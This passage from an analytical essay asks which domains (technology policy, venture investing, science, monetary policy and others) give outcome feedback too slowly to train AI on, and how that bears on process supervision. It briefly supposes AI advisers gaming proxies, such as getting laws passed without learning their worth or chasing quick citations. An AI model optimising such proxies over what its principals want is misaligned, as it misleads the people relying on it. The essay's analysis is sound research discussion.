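There are few comparable cases. Suppose 40 countries eventually regulate the technology, 20 with licences and 20 without, and people later agree on which policies turned out well. By the standard formula, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if licences raised the share of good results from 50% to about 90%. Even this is optimistic, because governments copy one another and the same global events affect them all. The adviser could also learn from how governments regulated nuclear power or genetically modified crops, but somebody would have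 to judge how similar those technologies are to the new one, which can't be determined from the records.

The government would soon have some early numbers, such as how many companies applied for licences, how much they invested and how many accidents occurred. Nobody could have validated these against the long-run result, because no country would have reached it yet. Accident counts are particularly uninformative when the policy is meant to prevent rare disasters. If the chance of a disaster is 2% a year without licences and 1% with them, the chance of ten years without one is

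$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82 \quad\text{without licences, and}\quad 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90 \quad\text{with them}$$

So ten quiet years are only about 1.1 times as likely with licences as without. A system rewarded for quiet years would learn almost nothing about which policy was safer, even though licences halve the risk.

A simulator would have to predict how companies, voters and other governments would respond, and how the technology would develop. An error in any of these predictions could reverse the answer, and researchers would have no completed case to check the simulator against. Even with perfect records, it would be hard to attribute results to a particular measure, because governments usually pass several together, often in response to events that would have changed the results anyway.

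The outcomes of national policy on a new technology are therefore clearly too slow to train on, though some of the work around it gets faster feedback. Lawyers can find a contradiction in a draft law within days, and companies can report their compliance costs within a year. Forecasts of whether parliament will pass the bill resolve within months. A developer who trained on all of these could produce an adviser that is very good at getting well-drafted laws passed but hasn't learned which laws are worth passing.

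This classification means only that a rival can't train on true outcomes or a good replacement for them. It does not show that process supervision would work well here. The panel that approves the adviser's proposals would also have very little evidence about what works.

### Start-ups and scientific discoveries

Venture capital, or investment in young companies, falls between these two cases. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) gives 8 to 12 years as the usual time for a start-up to reach a major sale, stock-market listing or very large funding round. It contains 9,000 anonymised founder profiles, mostly from American companies founded between 2010 and 2018, and estimates that about 45,000 comparable start-ups raised money in that period.

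The number of useful cases is much smaller than this suggests. Chen and colleagues count a founder as successful if the company was worth over $500 million when it was sold or listed, or if it raised more than that. About 1.9% of start-ups do this well, which would be roughly 855 of the 45,000, and the dataset already includes 810 successful founders. It may therefore contain most of the big successes from those years, in which case a developer couldn't get many more by collecting more profiles. The amount raised is also only a proxy for success, since a company that raised over $500 million and then collapsed would still count.

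Language models can extract some useful information from these profiles. When GPT-4o predicted success, it was right 29.1% of the time, in a dataset where 9% of companies succeeded. If the failures in the dataset are typical, the same error rates would make it right about 7.4% of the time at the real success rate of 1.9%, compared with 5.6% for leading venture firms. GPT-4o had no special training on the profiles, so these results don't show how much training on outcomes would add. Some of its success may also come from hindsight. Chen and colleagues removed names and dates, but the model still saw each company's industry, and its training data could have included which industries later boomed.

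Recent investments also differ from the older ones. The trade body NVCA (2026) counted 15,352 US venture deals in 2025, and AI companies received 65.4% of the money. Many of those deals won't have a clear result until the mid-2030s. Until then, a developer has to assume that what made founders successful in the 2010s also applies to AI companies in the 2020s.

Basic science has far more records. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2.1 million papers to make 720,341 pairs from the same field and period, each with one paper cited much more than the other. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their 30-billion-parameter model chose correctly for 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. On papers published in 2025, after the training period, it scored 83.1%, up from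 71.7%. They then used this kind of model as a judge to reward a second model for proposing promising research ideas.

*ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a similar way of training an AI reviewer. Instead of rewarding it for agreeing with other reviewers, the method compares its rating $r$, on a scale from 1 to 10, with the number of citations $c$ that the paper later received:

$$R = 10 - 1.8\left|\,r - \min\!\left(10, \frac{c}{5}\right)\right| + \text{bonus}$$

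The bonus is 4 if the paper received more than 150 citations and the reviewer rated it at least 7. For a paper with 20 citations, the reviewer earns 10 for a rating of 4 and 2.8 for a rating of 8. For a paper with 200 citations, the reviewer earns 14 for a rating of 10 and 2.8 for a rating of 6. Process supervision could use a reviewer rewarded this way as an overseer.

However, citations are only a proxy for scientific value, and early citations are a proxy for later ones. The 2025 papers in Tong and colleagues' test can have had only a year or two to collect citations. Recognition of the most important work takes much longer. *Interdisciplinarity* (2018) puts the average delay between a discovery's publication and its Nobel Prize at about 20 years. A system trained on citations could learn to propose fashionable work that is cited quickly, and there are too few Nobel Prizes to correct this.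 Citations therefore arrive soon enough to train on, but recognition of lasting importance is probably still too slow.

### Ten domains compared

The next table applies the same test to ten domains. The figures for online engagement come from the Netflix and Facebook experiments, and those for drugs, start-ups and science come from the studies above. Entries marked "roughly" are estimates made for this comparison.

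| Domain | Quick results | Slow outcome and its delay | Resolved cases of the slow outcome | In the slow regime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Tests, in seconds or minutes | Whether the code stays easy to maintain: roughly 2–10 years | Roughly thousands of public projects | No for working code; possibly for design |
| Online engagement | Clicks, in seconds | Average use over 63 days; effects of content quality over about two years | 1,098 versions in 200 Netflix experiments; few experiments last for years | No over months; borderline over years |
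| Drug development | Laboratory tests, in days or weeks | Benefit to patients: roughly 5–10 years | 14,451 Phase II and III trials | No for familiar kinds of drug; partly for new ones |
| Venture investing | Next funding round, in roughly 1–2 years | Major sale, listing or funding round: 8–12 years | About 45,000 start-ups, with perhaps 855 big successes | Borderline |
| Education policy | Test scores, within a year | Graduation or adult earnings: roughly 10–25 years | Millions of pupils, but roughly dozens of long randomised experiments | No for test scores; borderline for adult outcomes |
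| Monetary policy | Market reactions, in minutes | Inflation and employment: roughly 1–2 years | Roughly 80 decisions a decade per central bank | Mostly |
| Legislation | Drafting errors, in days | Social and economic effects: roughly 5–30 years | Many laws, but few that are closely comparable | Yes for new kinds of law |
| Large infrastructure | Engineering simulations, in hours or days | Whether the benefits justify the cost: roughly 10–50 years | Roughly hundreds of each type | No for structural design; mostly for choosing projects |
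| Basic science | Experimental results, often in days or months | Citations: a few years; Nobel Prize: about 20 years | 2.1 million papers; roughly a few hundred prizes | No for citations; probably for lasting importance |
| AI alignment research | Benchmark results, in days | Whether a method keeps a far more capable system safe: perhaps never known in time | None | No for benchmarks; yes for future safety |

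Many of these verdicts depend on what people count as the true outcome. A school that wants higher reading scores will have results within a year, while a government that cares about adult earnings may have to wait two decades. Developers can therefore make almost any domain look fast by choosing a goal that can be measured sooner. The adviser will then be good at reaching that goal, which may not be what the customer wanted.

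Monetary policy is hard to classify because the delay isn't extreme. A central bank sees most of the effects of an interest-rate decision within a couple of years, and economists have many models that simulate the economy. The main difficulties are that there are few cases to learn from and that it's hard to tell what each decision caused. Central banks tend to raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation may appear together in the data even if the policy is working. Someone who trusts economists' models to correct for this would not count monetary policy as too slow to train on.

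In AI alignment research, a team can test a method on current models within days, but the main question is whether it would also work on much more capable systems, which don't exist yet. Experiments on current models are a short-run measure that nobody can validate until those systems arrive. If the method then fails badly, the result may come too late to be useful. By these five questions, alignment research is the clearest example of the slow regime in the table.

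### How domains move in and out

Some domains leave the slow regime simply because records accumulate. If people make $\lambda$ comparable decisions a year and each takes $d$ years to resolve, then $t$ years after record-keeping begins the number of resolved cases is

$$N(t) = \lambda\,(t - d) \quad \text{for } t > d$$

Once the initial wait is over, the number of decisions can matter much more than the delay. About 5,000 American start-ups a year raised money in the period that Chen and colleagues studied. With an eight-year delay, ten years of records would contain 10,000 resolved cases. A central bank that makes eight decisions a year would have only 64 over the same ten years, even with a two-year delay.

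Old records can let developers train on a domain's slow outcomes much sooner, because those outcomes are already known. Wang and colleagues built their thousands of training questions from finished trials. They also note that official registries may post results years late, so better record-keeping could shorten the effective delay even if trials took just as long. In education, a government might be able to link school records from the 1990s to the same people's earnings today. That would give developers 30-year outcomes as soon as officials had matched the files, although schools have changed since then.

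Validating a short-run measure or improving a simulator can have a similar effect. For example, now that the nine-year results of the Californian job-training study are known, anyone running a similar programme could rely on 18 months of data.

Organisations can also prepare in advance to make outcomes easier to evaluate. Wei points out that reading code to check it is tedious, but once someone has written good test cases, anyone can check a new solution quickly. Governments can similarly introduce a reform in randomly chosen districts first. This doesn't shorten the wait, but it makes the results much easier to attribute to the reform, and so more useful for training.

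All these routes require either using outcomes that have already happened or waiting for new ones. In education, developers can avoid the wait by training on data about children who grew up long ago, but no such data exists for policy on a new technology because nobody has lived through the long-run effects.

Domains can also become slower to train on. Huang (2026), in *The VC Convergence Era*, reports that the median time for start-ups valued at over $1 billion to be sold or listed rose from 6.1 years in 2016 to 9.2 years in 2025. *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) found that the gap between discovery and prize was growing in every discipline, and fastest in physics. A domain can become slower relative to AI development even when nothing in it changes. A 63-day experiment can be run five times in a row if a developer spends a year on each model, but only once if the developer spends 90 days.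 A sudden change, such as a new technology that transforms an industry, can also make a domain slower to train on by making old records less comparable.

### Long projects that were never slow

Some tasks take years to complete but only minutes to check. Wei's example is a website like Instagram, which a team of engineers might need years to write, though an ordinary user can quickly see whether it works. The feedback delay starts when the work is done, so software like this is a fast domain. Developers can also train on parts of the project before the whole is finished, for example by testing each function as soon as the AI has written it.

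The James Webb Space Telescope, Ought's example of a project that people trusted part by part, is similar. For this to work, the success of the whole must follow from the success of the parts. Suppose a project has 200 parts, all of which must work, and that they fail independently. If each part works with probability 0.999, the chance that the whole project works is

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

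If each part works with probability 0.99, the chance that they all work falls to about 0.13, so engineers have to test each part very thoroughly. To be 95% confident that a part is at least 99.9% reliable, they would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. That is easy for a piece of software but may be impossible for a sunshield that has to unfold in space. Tests of single parts would also miss failures caused by two parts interacting.

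Breaking a long task into short pieces, as Ought recommends, probably helps overseers, but it may also let a rival test each piece and train on the results. Engineers could soundly approve each of the telescope's modules largely because they could measure its performance, and a rival could use those measurements as rewards. A project that divides into testable pieces may therefore suit process supervision, but slow outcomes don't make process supervision more competitive there.

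Most large projects have some outcomes that can be checked early and others that take years to arrive. Engineers can test a new railway's bridges and signals before it opens, but they must wait to see whether enough people will use it in thirty years. An AI system might learn from simulations and measurements to design the bridges, while the choice of route still depends on somebody's judgement or a forecast that nobody can check in time.
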